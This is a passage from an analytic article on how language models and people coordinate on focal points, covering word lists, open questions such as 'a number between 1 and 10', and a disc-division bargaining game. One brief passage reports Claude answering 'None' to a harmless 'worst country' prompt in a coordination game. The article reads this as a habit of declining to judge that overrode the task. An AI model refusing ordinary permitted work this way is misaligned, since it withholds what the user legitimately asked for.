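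Over many shuffles, a model that always does this will choose each option equally often. It will therefore match people exactly as often as random choice would, with a cross-group index of 1. That might seem to explain why mixing GPT-oss-120B's answers with the students' did about as much damage as mixing in random ones. But it can't be the whole explanation. With only three orders, such a model would still have an expected NCI of about 2.3, so the pooled index for the Nottingham coordinate task would be

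¼ × 2.18 + ¼ × 2.3 + ½ × 1 = 1.62

This is 0.56 below the students' own index, but the actual drop was 0.87. GPT-oss-120B probably also favored options that the students tended to avoid.

Order also affects models' choices outside coordination games. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that most models choosing from long lists of candidates favour those near the top, and that the effect is particularly strong in smaller models. It persists when the numbering runs backwards, so the models are responding to an option's position rather than its number. On five-option questions, *SCOPE* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Llama models favoured the first option, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the middle ones relatively often. Two models that favour different positions could therefore fail to coordinate even if they saw the options in the same order.

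Aharon and colleagues call the rule of choosing the first option uninformative and say that people rarely use it, but both claims depend on how the options are displayed. When Sontuoso and Bhatia showed Americans three words in a fixed order, people chose the top word far more often than the others. The rule works perfectly if both players see the same order, and the models' prompt gave no indication that a partner might see a different one.

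### A lean towards central options

Aharon and colleagues also compared the kinds of option that people and models favour, using four categories from earlier research on focal points. An option has uniqueness if it is the only one with some property, and it is a "uniqueness complement" if it is the only one without a property that the others share. It has centrality if everything else is symmetric around it, and extremeness if it has the most or the least of something. The researchers had another language model, GPT-5.2, assign each answer to one or more of these categories, then compared the students' choices with those of GPT-oss-120B at its highest reasoning setting.

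In Nottingham, the students' choices covered every group except uniqueness complements, while the model's were concentrated on central options. Aharon and colleagues think this helps explain why models did worse there. In Amsterdam, the model's choices were more evenly spread. The students there favoured extreme options when picking or guessing but moved towards uniqueness complements when coordinating. Mannheim is a uniqueness complement because it is the only city on its list that isn't a capital.

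These results depend on how GPT-5.2 sorted the options into groups, and the groups are hard to keep apart. Ontario counts as unique because it is the only Canadian option, and as a uniqueness complement because it is the only option outside the United States. Aharon and colleagues describe the year 2000 as central in one passage, although it is the largest number on its list and so extreme by their own definition. It is also hard to say what the centre of a list of prizes would be. The models may well lean towards central options in some sense, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the order effect, which anyone can check by shuffling the list.

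(Centrality here has to do with what the options mean. An option in the middle of the printed list, of the kind that Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose in *SCOPE*, need not be central in this sense.)

### Three kinds of added advice

To see whether they could improve coordination without retraining the models, Aharon and colleagues added advice to the plain prompt in three ways.

The distinctiveness prompt recommends an option that is "entirely different from the others", for example one from a different category. (The researchers call this prompt "saliency" and describe it as asking for what is most salient to humans, but its wording doesn't mention people.)

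The focal-properties prompt defines the four properties above and instructs the model to look for the only option that has one of them. If several options qualify, the prompt instructs the model to prefer a unique one, then an extreme one, then a central one, then a uniqueness complement.

The culture prompt tells the model that it is from Nottingham, or from Amsterdam for the other lists. In the coordinate task, the prompt also describes the partner as "another human from Nottingham" instead of "another LLM", and tells the model to decide according to what the two of them, as people from there, would like to do or obtain.

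The table gives each family's NCI in the coordinate task.

| | Llama, Amsterdam | Qwen, Amsterdam | Llama, Nottingham | Qwen, Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Distinctiveness | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| Focal properties | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 1.77 |
| Culture | 2.59 | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.31 |
| *Students, for comparison* | *1.85* | *1.85* | *2.18* | *2.18* |

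Only the culture prompt raised the NCI in every column. The distinctiveness prompt raised it in Amsterdam but lowered it in Nottingham. The focal-properties prompt lowered it in three of the four columns, even though it ranks the properties carefully. A rule that puts uniqueness first can still lead two models to different answers, because almost any option is the only one with some property.

The pattern was similar when the researchers pooled the seven models from different companies. The culture prompt raised their scores to the students' level or higher in both cities, and the other two prompts had little effect. But none of these scores measures whether the models' choices matched people's.

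### The same score for a different answer

On the list of places, the culture prompt did not help the models. The distinctiveness prompt brought them about level with the students at coordinating (2.86 against 2.88), but that improvement is misleading because the models settled on Ontario and the students on Florida.

An NCI of about 2.9 on five options means that between 70 and 75% of the answers were the same. Suppose that three quarters of the students chose Florida, three quarters of the models' answers were Ontario, and the remaining answers in each group were spread evenly over the other four places. Two students would match 58% of the time, and so would two models. A student and a model would match 11% of the time, about half as often as if the model had chosen at random.

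Much the same happened with the prizes. Under the distinctiveness prompt, the models' NCI in the coordinate task rose from 2.71 to 3.25, which Aharon and colleagues present as approaching human performance. But the models now most often chose "win nothing", the only option without a reward, while nearly all the students had chosen money.

Ontario and "win nothing" both look like odd ones out that were deliberately added to their lists, like Mannheim and Calais. If Bardsley and colleagues intended this, the models found an answer that the designers had thought of but the students had passed over. Two team reasoners looking for the odd one out would have made the same choice. But the prompt had recommended this choice to the models, so it is little evidence of what stands out to them unprompted.

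They also followed the recommendation less reliably when they had to match a partner. On the list of places, their NCI under this prompt was 4.96 when picking, 4.75 when guessing and 2.86 when coordinating. Perhaps the mention of a shared reward led them to treat it as uncertain whether the partner had received the same advice, which the prompt does not specify.

Aharon and colleagues again pooled students' answers with GPT-oss-120B's, this time under each prompt, which shows how the advice changed the match with people across all the lists. The second and third columns below give the change from the students' own NCI in the coordinate task. The last two columns estimate the cross-group index with the earlier formula, assuming that the model's own NCI was 2. Every 0.5 above 2 would lower the estimate by 0.25.

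| | Change, Amsterdam | Change, Nottingham | Cross-group index, Amsterdam | Cross-group index, Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.54 | −0.87 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Distinctiveness | +0.01 | −1.04 | 1.80 | 0.19 |
| Focal properties | −0.06 | −0.66 | 1.66 | 0.95 |
| Culture | −0.09 | −0.49 | 1.60 | 1.29 |
| *Two students, for comparison* | | | *1.85* | *2.18* |

Of the four prompts, the distinctiveness prompt gave the best result in Amsterdam and the worst in Nottingham. This fits the students' preference for Mannheim in Amsterdam and for Paris over Calais in Nottingham. The prompt may have made GPT-oss-120B almost as good a partner as another student in Amsterdam, but a worse partner than a random chooser in Nottingham. The Nottingham comparison doesn't depend on the assumed NCI, because even a model that spread its answers evenly could not have had a cross-group index above 0.69.

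People did not share a single focal point, so the prompt could not bring the models closer to one. The prompt made the models look for the odd one out, which helps them coordinate with people who do the same.

### More reasoning did not help

GPT-oss has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, and it writes more before answering at the higher settings. Aharon and colleagues tried all three on both sizes of the model and found no clear sign that more reasoning raised the NCI, and sometimes more reasoning lowered it. This was surprising because earlier research had found that people coordinate better when they reason more about the task. One reason may be that GPT-oss-120B, according to its logs, often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then took the first option anyway.

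The researchers also describe some choices as overthinking. Under the culture prompt and at the high setting, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest, a local football club, won the league that year. From a list of colours it chose red, the club's official colour.

The model's facts were correct, and the prompt had told it to decide as a person from Nottingham would, which partly explains the mistake. Choosing 1978 was a mistake because a partner would have to think of football instead of the millennium and then pick the same season. Aharon and colleagues don't report what the model chose on these lists at the low setting, so the examples can't show that the extra reasoning caused the mistake.

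The result may also not hold for other models or other tasks. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models open questions, such as naming any city in the world, and measured how often two copies of a model gave the same answer. When the copies were trying to match, those of Microsoft's Phi-4 matched 65% of the time and those of a version trained for reasoning matched 74% of the time. Although these are two differently trained models rather than one model at two settings, the difference is in the opposite direction from that result.

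### Sharing what stands out, or predicting it

The culture prompt worked most clearly on the times of the week. The models nearly always chose Saturday night and scored 4.74 in the coordinate task, which corresponds to about 97% of answers. Saturday night may stand out to models as it does to people once a prompt cues it, or the models may have predicted what people from Nottingham would say.

The home city, the human partner or the advice in the prompt could have produced the improvement, so it is difficult to tell which did. Naming Nottingham might even have led a model to draw on the published experiment.

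In the pick task, which has no partner, the culture prompt changes only the model's own identity and the advice. The models still chose Saturday night almost every time (NCI 4.67), so that choice doesn't depend on having a human partner.

Real students who were picking had two main favourites but also chose every other option fairly often. The models repeatedly gave the answer of a typical resident, while actual residents differed. This helps with coordination, because a typical answer is often a good guess, but it is a poor imitation of how people in Nottingham pick.

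To test the partner's identity separately, Ballestero and colleagues put their open questions to 16 models and changed only "another LLM" to "another person". The models appear to have registered the change, since their written reasoning now often referred to a human partner. But when copies of the same model were trying to match, their rate of agreement rose by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

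This doesn't show whether it would help a model match a person, because all the copies could have switched from Paris to New York without affecting how often they agreed. The same applies to another of their experiments, in which they gave the models personas based on the age, occupation and other characteristics of their human participants. The models' rates of agreement moved closer to the human rates, but that doesn't show that the models chose answers more like people's.

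For the word lists, the pooled samples are better evidence. On the Nottingham coordinate task, the combined NCI was 0.87 below the students' own under the plain prompt and 0.49 below under the culture prompt. The match with the students therefore improved, unless GPT-oss-120B's own NCI rose by more than about 1.5, which seems unlikely because Llama's and Qwen's rose by less than 0.2. But if GPT-oss-120B's own NCI was between 2 and 2.5, it would have matched a student only 21 to 26% of the time on a list of five options, little better than the 20% expected from random choice.

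Aharon and colleagues say that gains from the culture prompt show alignment with what is salient to one population, not to people in general. The gains may not show even that, because a model can predict what a population will choose without sharing its sense of what stands out. A model that shares people's sense of what stands out will tend to choose their focal points without any description of the partner, whereas one that only predicts might choose the prime number by default but 2000 when told that the partner is a student.

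People also predict what others will pick, and the Nottingham students' NCI of 1.98 in the guess task shows that their predictions were similar. But they were guessing about people much like themselves, so each could start from what came to mind first. A model whose own first choice differs from its partner's has to rely on what it knows about that partner.

Either method wins the prize if it leads to the right answer, but the accuracy of a prediction depends on the description it is based on. The culture prompt included the city, but not that the partner was a student or that the year was 2001. That description could lead a model to the year of Nottingham Forest's league title, but gave it no reason to consider the birth years of its partner's friends.

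Players can also fail to coordinate when both try to predict the other's choice. In Sontuoso and Bhatia's experiment, people who knew that their partner lived in the other country chose the word typical of that country more often than the word typical of their own. If an American and a Briton both do this, they swap words and still don't match. The same could happen when a person tries to predict a model's choice while the model tries to predict the person's.

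## Naming a number, a city or a word with no list to choose from

On the word lists, models often chose the first option. They can't do that with an open question such as "name any flower", which has no list. The number of possible answers also isn't fixed, so we can calculate the chance of a match but not an NCI.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, asked two groups of people open-ended questions. People in the first group could answer however they wished. In the second, each person earned money for giving the same answer as an unknown partner in the same room. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, reproduces the results for four of the questions. The percentages are consistent with 88 people in the first group and 90 in the second.

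| Question | Top answer when free | Top answer when matching | Share of free answerers who gave the matchers' top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive number | 7 (11.4%) | 1 (40.0%) | 4.5% |
| Any year | 1971 (8.0%) | 1990 (61.1%) | 6.8% |
| Any colour | Blue (38.6%) | Red (58.9%) | 33.0% |
| Any flower | Rose (35.2%) | Rose (66.7%) | 35.2% |

The change is clearest in the number question. Hardly anyone named 1 freely, but it became by far the most common answer once people had a partner to match. When Schelling had earlier put the question to people informally, two fifths also chose 1, according to *Focal Points* (Janssen, 1997). Schelling argued that there are too many favourites, such as 3 and 7, and no good way to choose among them, but there is only one smallest positive whole number. People can reason their way to 1 even if it would never have been their first thought.

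Still, 60% of the matchers chose something else. Some stayed with 7 (14.4%), and others chose 10 (13.3%) or 2 (11.1%). Two matchers drawn at random would have agreed only about one time in five.

The change of year is easier to explain, because 1990 was the year of the experiment. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) reports that many people answering freely named their birth year or home town, while most of those trying to match chose 1990 and, for a city in England, London. Rasmusen's *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games* (2017) notes that 6% of people answering freely named 25 December as a day of the year, compared with 44% of those trying to match.

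We can't tell from these answers how the matchers reasoned. Someone might choose 1 because it is the smallest positive number, or because they wrongly believe that many people would name it anyway. Bardsley and Ule point out that such mistaken beliefs could explain the 1994 results, so the later experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham added a guess task.

### Seventy-five prompts for five models

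The forum post *Can LLMs Coordinate?* describes a similar game for five reasoning models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models answered 75 short prompts, from "A capital in Europe" to "A surprising word". They were told that other AI models were answering the same prompt, and that each would score one point for every other model whose answer matched its own exactly, so the highest possible score was 4 points per prompt. Differences in capitalization and punctuation were ignored.

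GPT-5 scored highest, with 138 points over the 75 prompts (1.84 per prompt), followed by Claude and Grok with 128 each, DeepSeek with 127 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 123 (1.64 per prompt). This ranking means little, because only 15 points separate first from last and the post gives just one answer per model for each prompt. The scores add up to 644 points, and each matching pair of answers earns two points, one for each model. So 322 of the 750 possible pairs matched, or 43%. On average, the models agreed about as much as they would if they split three to two on every prompt.

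The average hides a wide range:

| Prompt | Answers |
|---|---|
| A number between 1 and 10 | All five: 7 |
| A minor lake | All five: pond |
| A minor town in the USA | Four: Springfield |
| An unusual phrase | Four: "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" |
| The worst country | Four: North Korea; Claude: "None" |
| An animal | Dog and cat, except for Grok: llama |
| A rich man | Five different answers |

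(The unusual phrase is the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a sentence that is grammatical but makes no sense.)

The author had also expected the models to agree fully on "a moon", "an island" and "an AI model", but they didn't. Grok named itself as the AI model, which the other models were unlikely to choose.

Some of the variation in the answers may come from the format. The answers to "A rich man" included "and a poor man" and "If I were a Rich Man", which read like attempts to continue a text or recall a title. One commenter thought the models had misunderstood the task. The author replied that the reasoning he had looked at showed they understood it, and that models tended to give strange answers when they could find no obvious one. The scoring was also strict. When asked for the funniest joke, DeepSeek and Grok both told the one about two hunters, but this counted as a failure because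 their versions, each more than 400 characters long, did not match word for word.

### Setting the answers beside people's

Only a few of these prompts resemble questions that experimenters have asked people, and even those are worded differently, so any comparison is informal.

The post gives the models' choice of Paris as a capital in Europe as an example of them doing well. Most of the British participants chose London when they had to name the same city in England, and most of the Nottingham coordinators chose Paris from their list of five cities. In all three cases, the popular choice was the most famous city.

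The models all said 7, while the most common human answer was 1. These answers don't show that people and models disagree, because people could name any positive number and the models had to pick one from 1 to 10. The upper limit makes 1 less special, since 10 is an endpoint too, and people given the same range might well move towards 7.

It is also hard to say whether the models or people coordinated better. The author agreed with a commenter that the models were probably superhuman at this task, at least compared with people answering quickly, but neither had any human answers to these prompts. In the 1994 data, two people trying to match would have agreed at least 20% of the time on a number, 38% on a year, 42% on a colour and 46% on a flower. (The true figures are slightly higher, because Geurts lists only the most common answers.) Janssen reports 80% for a car manufacturer and 79% for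 a mountain, from other questions in the same researchers' 1994 experiments. Human agreement thus depends heavily on the question, and the models' 43% is an average over prompts that include some very vague ones, such as "a surprising word", on which people might do much worse than on a flower.

### Shared habits or a search for a common answer

A commenter on *Can LLMs Coordinate?* objected that the models weren't really coordinating. The commenter argued that because the models had learned from similar data, they would tend to give similar answers whether or not they considered each other, and that the experiment could not distinguish these cases.

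The author disagreed and quoted Claude's reasoning about "An island". Claude described the prompt as a coordination game and looked for the most common or obvious answer, which it called a "Schelling point", a term the instructions had not used.

This is good evidence that Claude recognised the kind of game it was in, but weaker evidence that recognising the game changed its answer. A model might write a paragraph about what others would say and then give the island it would have named anyway. It might also use that reasoning to choose and still reach the same answer, as when a person whose favourite flower is the rose works out that a partner will probably say "rose" too.

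Some of the answers suggest that habit can override the instruction. Claude's "None" for the worst country looks like a habit of declining to judge countries, and Claude lost up to four points by it. Grok's "Grok" may be another case. The agreement on "pond" is harder to interpret. It impressed the author because "pond" seemed to him an unnatural reply to "A minor lake". But a dictionary or a crossword would define a pond in roughly those words, so five models might each answer "pond" without any reasoning about the others' answers.

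Giving the same models the same prompts without the matching instruction would test whether they agree because of the instruction or out of shared habit. The author suggested this himself, with a prompt that asks for a very short answer but doesn't mention points or other models. If "pond" and "Springfield" came up just as often, a shared habit would be enough to explain them. If the models agreed more when asked to match, as people did on the rose, the instruction must have contributed to the agreement. The most convincing result would be a different top answer, like the human change from 7 to 1, since a habit that produces one answer can't by itself explain a switch to another.

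Each prompt would need many runs under both instructions. A model that answers "pond" 60% of the time and one that answers it 95% of the time can easily give the same answer in a single run, and an experiment that recorded only one answer from each chooser would miss the rise from 35% to 67% for the rose.

Aharon and colleagues ran this control on their word lists. Most of the agreement within the Llama and Qwen families was already there when the models were asked only to pick a word. This favours the commenter's view, although the study used different models and had them choose from short lists.

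### The numbers that models give by default

For one of the 75 prompts, research on "random" numbers can partly fill the gap. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked small, downloadable models for a random integer between 1 and some upper limit. Ansari calculated the probability each model gave to every number in the range, rather than collecting samples. The study covers 18 model lines. Many were tested both as base models, which have only learned to predict text, and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns them into assistants.

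When asked for a number between 1 and 10, the tuned models' most likely answer was 7 in 28 of 33 cases, where a case is one model with one prompt format. Suppose the five models in the forum experiment had similar habits and always gave their most likely number. Five cases drawn at random from the 33 would all give 7 about 41% of the time, with no attempt to match. The unanimous 7, one of the post's most impressive-looking results, is therefore poor evidence of strategic thinking.

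People favour 7 as well. Ansari cites the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who asked passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across this study and three earlier ones, 28.4% of 1,770 people said 7. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people want an answer that looks spontaneous, so they avoid the endpoints, the even numbers and other digits that seem too obvious.

A matching game requires nearly the opposite, because an obvious answer is an advantage. When people had to match, they moved towards 1 and, to a lesser extent, 10. Ansari's tuned models almost never gave either endpoint of the range, whatever the upper limit. Unlike base models, they also avoided multiples of ten. If a tuned model kept this habit in a game with people who were choosing 1, it would almost always lose.

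With larger ranges, the models no longer favour the same number. Between 1 and 30, one of Google's tuned Gemma 3 models gave 17 practically every time, while a smaller one gave 15 with a probability of 99.7%. Two copies of the same model would nearly always match, but the two different models would match each other less than 1% of the time, compared with 3.3% for random choice. The base models' preferences did not predict which number a tuned model would favour. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) traces how Qwen3 models come to favour 17 or 15 in this range, but it does not establish where in training such preferences arise.

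Between 1 and 100, tuned models' most common favourite was 42. People seem to prefer numbers with a 7 in them. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) describes a YouTube channel's survey of 200,000 people, in which popular choices included 7, 37, 73 and 77, and multiples of ten were the least popular. The same study reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured 47 and 57, followed by 42 and 73. So people and models both avoid round numbers when picking a number that should seem random, but they don't necessarily choose the same alternatives.

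These studies are an imperfect substitute for the missing control. None of the models Ansari tested took part in the forum experiment, and asking for a "random" number may push a model away from obvious answers in a way that asking for "A number between 1 and 10" does not. The studies also cover only numbers, so we can't use them to check whether "pond" or "Springfield" is a default answer too.

Asking for a number between 1 and 100, with and without the matching instruction, would be much more informative than asking for one between 1 and 10. For ranges above 10, no number was the favourite in more than 42% of Ansari's tuned cases, so five models relying on habit would all give the same number less than 2% of the time. If the models switched to 1, 50 or 100, which Ansari's tuned models almost never gave, they would be doing what people did when they switched from 7 to 1. People would also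 have to answer the same question, since they might settle on a different number.

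## Dividing discs on a board without talking

On the word lists, players earned the same whether they matched on Paris or Rome, so they had nothing to disagree about. The Bargaining Table adds a conflict. Players still have to match their choices without talking, but each match gives points to only one of them.

Two players, Blue and Yellow, each have a square on a nine-by-nine board. The board also holds several discs worth a few points each. Each player privately assigns every disc to one of the two squares. If both assign a disc to the same square, that square's owner earns the disc's value. If they disagree, each loses 20% of the disc's value, even if each gave the disc to the other.

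Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, introduced a harsher version, in which both players got nothing at all if they claimed even one disc in common. Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer (2020), in *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance in Divergent Interest*, used the 20% penalty, and Aharon and colleagues later gave the same game to language models. (The students' second square was orange, but the models' prompt calls it yellow.)

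### One board, worked through

On the first of the ten boards, Blue's square is in row 6, column 2, and Yellow's is in row 6, column 9. The table gives the straight-line distance from each disc to the two squares.

| Disc (row, column) | Value | Distance to Blue | Distance to Yellow | Nearer side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1) | 3 | 2.2 | 8.2 | Blue |
| (4, 4) | 3 | 2.8 | 5.4 | Blue |
| (1, 7) | 3 | 7.1 | 5.4 | Yellow |
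| (1, 8) | 1 | 7.8 | 5.1 | Yellow |
| (9, 8) | 2 | 6.7 | 3.2 | Yellow |

If both players assign each disc to the nearer square, they earn 6 points each. The nearness rule is more useful than equality for finding this equal division because it picks out only one division, whereas there are six ways to split these discs evenly. Blue could take any two of the 3s, or any one of the 3s along with the 1 and the 2. Two players who each picked one of the six at random would choose the same division only one time in six.

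Now suppose that Yellow also claims the disc at (4, 4), while both players follow the nearness rule everywhere else. Each loses 0.6 points on that disc, so Blue ends up with 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 and Yellow with 6 − 0.6 = 5.4. Yellow's attempt to gain 3 points has lowered Yellow's score by 0.6 and Blue's by 3.6.

With five discs, each player has 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, so there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations. The equilibria are the 32 combinations in which the players agree on every disc. In any of these, a player who changed an assignment would only turn an agreed disc into a penalty. In any other combination, either player could do better by giving way on a disputed disc. (For *k* discs, Aharon and colleagues correctly count 2ᵏ equilibria, but they give the number of combinations as 2ᵏ⁺¹, which would be 64 here. It should be 2²ᵏ.)

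One of the 32 equilibria gives Blue all 12 points, and another gives Yellow all 12. As with heads or tails, the theory does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

### How students divided the discs

Mizrahi and colleagues recruited 93 university students, of whom 41 played Blue and 52 played Yellow. The students played ten boards without learning the results in between, so nobody could reward or punish a partner. Over the ten boards, the nearness rule would give each side 52 of the 104 points, but it divides the points evenly on only two boards. It favours Blue on four and Yellow on four, in one case by 9 points to 1.

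On the uneven boards, many students did not follow the rule. Students favoured by the rule claimed on average about 84% of the discs it would have given them, while those it disfavoured claimed nearly twice their share. Both groups moved towards an even split, which would have worked if the favoured students had left the same discs that the others claimed.

Another 38 students played randomly generated boards and followed the nearness rule completely on 131 of 380 (34%). Mizrahi and colleagues used these data to build a program that predicted whether a student would do this. It was right 85% of the time when given the student's social value orientation, a measure of how much a person cares about others' payoffs, and 68% of the time when given only the board. Always predicting "no" would have been right 66% of the time, so the features of the board added very little.

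The 85% may overstate the importance of social value orientation. The researchers tested the program on randomly chosen observations, so its training data usually included the same student's choices on other boards. An exact orientation score could have helped the program identify the student.

They also designed players that follow fixed rules. The cooperative player always assigns discs by nearness, and the greedy player claims every disc. An adaptive player estimates the chance that its opponent will follow the nearness rule on a given board, then cooperates with that probability and otherwise plays greedily.

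Greedy claims can raise a player's expected score because the penalty is small. If your partner will let you have a disc worth *v* with probability *p*, your expected score from claiming it is *pv* − 0.2(1 − *p*)*v*. Your expected score from giving it away is −0.2*pv*, because you lose points if your partner gives it away too. Claiming is better whenever *p* is more than 1/7. A player who cares only about points should therefore leave a disc alone only when the chance that the partner will claim it is above 6/7, or about 86%.

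### Conflicting interests weaken focal points

The students' departures from the nearness rule fit a wider pattern in which focal points help players coordinate less when their interests conflict. In Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's experiment with options X and Y, a ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to make players match less often than chance. Focal points work somewhat better when players claim objects on a board, but they still weaken as the conflict grows.

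In their survey, Isoni and colleagues report the results for the original Bargaining Table. The simplest boards had two discs, and the players had to claim different discs to earn anything. On some boards each disc lay close to one player's square, and on others the layout favoured neither player. The results table shows the share of the available money that pairs could expect to earn.

| Values of the two discs | Each disc near one player | Neutral layout |
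|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Two people who each claimed one disc at random would earn 50% on average. Nearness raised earnings far above 50% when the discs were equally valuable and still helped noticeably when they were worth 6 and 5. When they were worth 10 and 1, nearness made no significant difference, and pairs did worse than random choice because too many people claimed the disc worth 10.

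Conflicts of interest reduced coordination more than unequal payoffs did. In the survey's "pizza night" game, a couple has to meet at one of two pizza restaurants, and one partner will enjoy the meal more than the other wherever they meet. The payoffs are unequal, but neither partner has a reason to prefer one restaurant. Pairs coordinated less often than when their payoffs were equal, but more often than when each preferred a different outcome, even with payoffs as far apart as 17 and 4.

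*Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) found that hiding the other player's payoffs does not solve the problem either. Players still paid attention to their own payoffs, although this could not help them coordinate, and cues such as nearness had little effect.

*Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points* (Sitzia and Zheng, 2019) compared individuals with groups of two. The groups chose the focal option more often when interests were aligned. When interests conflicted, the groups outperformed individuals only if the conflict was small, and only in a different game, in which players had to choose the same slice of a pie.

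Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, found that players were more likely to claim near discs than far ones, but that players favoured by the layout sometimes turned down the advantage. The students who claimed only 84% of their share under the nearness rule seem to have done the same. A generous player can cause a mismatch as easily as a greedy one, because a partner who follows the rule will not claim the disc the generous player leaves.

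When players can talk, equality matters more than nearness. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014), players exchanged proposals until a deadline and mostly agreed on divisions that wasted nothing and were as equal as possible. When there were several such divisions, nearness influenced who got the larger share, according to the survey.

### Pairing a language model with a student

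Aharon and colleagues described the boards to language models in words and coordinates, and scored the models' assignments against those the students had already made. Their prompt refers only to "the other player", who could be a person or a model, whereas the prompts for the word lists mention "another LLM".

The table shows average total payoffs over the ten boards. I calculated only the last column, from the joint payoff, as explained below.

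| Player | Own payoff | Student partner's payoff | Joint payoff | Share of value assigned alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student as Blue | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 | 64% |
| GPT-oss-120B as Blue | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 | 70% |
| GPT-oss-120B as Yellow | 33.6 | 27.7 | 61.3 | 71% |
| Cooperative rule as Blue | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 | 74% |
| Cooperative rule as Yellow | 37.3 | 38.5 | 75.7 | 81% |
| Greedy rule as Blue | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 | 47% |
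| Greedy rule as Yellow | 40.2 | −10.6 | 29.6 | 49% |

The joint payoff depends only on how much of the value the two players assigned alike. If they agree on discs worth *A* points out of 104, they earn *A* together and lose 0.4 × (104 − *A*) in penalties, so

Joint payoff = 1.4*A* − 41.6

For two students, this gives *A* = 66.5, or 64% of the value. A player who tossed a coin for every disc would agree with any partner on half of the value, for a joint payoff of 31.2. The greedy rule gives the pair a slightly lower joint payoff than that, although the player who follows it earns more than any other player in the table.

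Students did better with GPT-oss-120B as a partner than with another student. Since each disc has two possible assignments, doubling the last column gives a version of the cross-group index weighted by value. Two students score about 1.28, and a student with GPT-oss-120B scores about 1.41. On the Nottingham word lists, the same model matched students at or below the rate expected from random choice. Nearness may be easier to coordinate on than Florida's fame, because both players can work it out from the board without knowing anything about each other's culture.

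The model still did worse than the simple cooperative rule, which assigns each disc by nearness. Yellow students followed that rule for 74% of the value and Blue students for 81%. If they were equally likely to depart from it on every disc, a Yellow and a Blue student would agree on about 64% of the value (0.806 × 0.736 + 0.194 × 0.264), which matches the observed agreement.

On the same assumption, GPT-oss-120B followed nearness on discs worth about 93% of the value as Blue and 84% as Yellow, more than the students did in either role. These are rough estimates, and the true figures could be lower, because a model would have lost nothing by ignoring nearness on discs that divided the students evenly.

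### What the payoffs leave out

The payoffs do not show whether the model assigned the same discs as people, because different patterns of play can produce the same scores. On the worked board, if Yellow follows the nearness rule, Blue gets 2.4 and Yellow gets 5.4 whether Blue gives away the disc at (8, 1) or the one at (4, 4). The payoffs are also the same if Blue follows the rule and Yellow greedily claims the disc at (4, 4).

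A high joint payoff shows that the model's choices fit those of students on the other side, but the model may still have played differently from students on its own side. As Blue, GPT-oss-120B agreed with Yellow students more than Blue students did, so some of its choices must have differed from those of the Blue students.

Aharon and colleagues report payoffs and missed equilibria, but they do not compare the model's choices with people's disc by disc. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether the model, like the students, moved towards equality when dividing the discs by nearness gave one side most of the points, because the totals combine the two even boards with the eight uneven ones.

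### Model size, reasoning and prompts

Aharon and colleagues also compared the two sizes of GPT-oss under five prompts, with the model playing Blue. They told it to maximise its own payoff in one prompt and the joint payoff in another. In a third, they told it to anticipate the other player's moves and prefer discs that player was unlikely to take. A fourth was a version of the focal-properties prompt from the word lists.

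| Prompt | 20B: model | 20B: student | 20B: joint | 120B: model | 120B: student | 120B: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.5 | 18.8 | 47.3 | 28.5 | 32.0 | 60.6 |
| Maximise joint payoff | 29.9 | 18.1 | 48.0 | 29.1 | 32.9 | 62.0 |
| Maximise own payoff | 25.3 | 15.0 | 40.3 | 27.3 | 31.5 | 58.8 |
| Anticipate the partner | 24.3 | 26.4 | 50.7 | 28.4 | 33.3 | 61.6 |
| Focal properties | 26.9 | 9.6 | 36.5 | 28.7 | 30.2 | 58.9 |

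Model size mattered more than the prompt. Under every prompt, the larger model did better than a second student would have, and the smaller one did worse. With the plain prompt, switching from the smaller model to the larger one raised the student's payoff from 18.8 to 32.0 but left the model's unchanged. The smaller model may simply have been worse at working out distances from coordinates, but the payoffs aren't enough to confirm that.

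GPT-oss-120B did not play like the greedy rule even when told to maximise its own payoff. It earned 27.3 points, slightly less than under the plain prompt and about 10 less than it would have earned by claiming every disc. Its play may still have been reasonable. Claiming every disc works against these students because they often gave way, but if both players did it, each would lose 20.8 points, and the prompt did not say how the other player would behave.

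More reasoning made little difference, as on the word lists. Averaged over the two sizes, the joint payoff under the plain prompt was 53.1 at the low reasoning setting, 55.1 at medium and 53.6 at high. When the prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff, the joint payoff rose from 46.6 at low to 51.0 at medium and high. With the focal-properties prompt, the student's payoff fell steadily as the model reasoned more, from 21.2 to 18.6.

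Under the plain prompt, the Llama and Qwen models earned slightly more for themselves than GPT-oss did because they cooperated less. GPT-oss scored higher under the other prompts.

### Simultaneous claims on money

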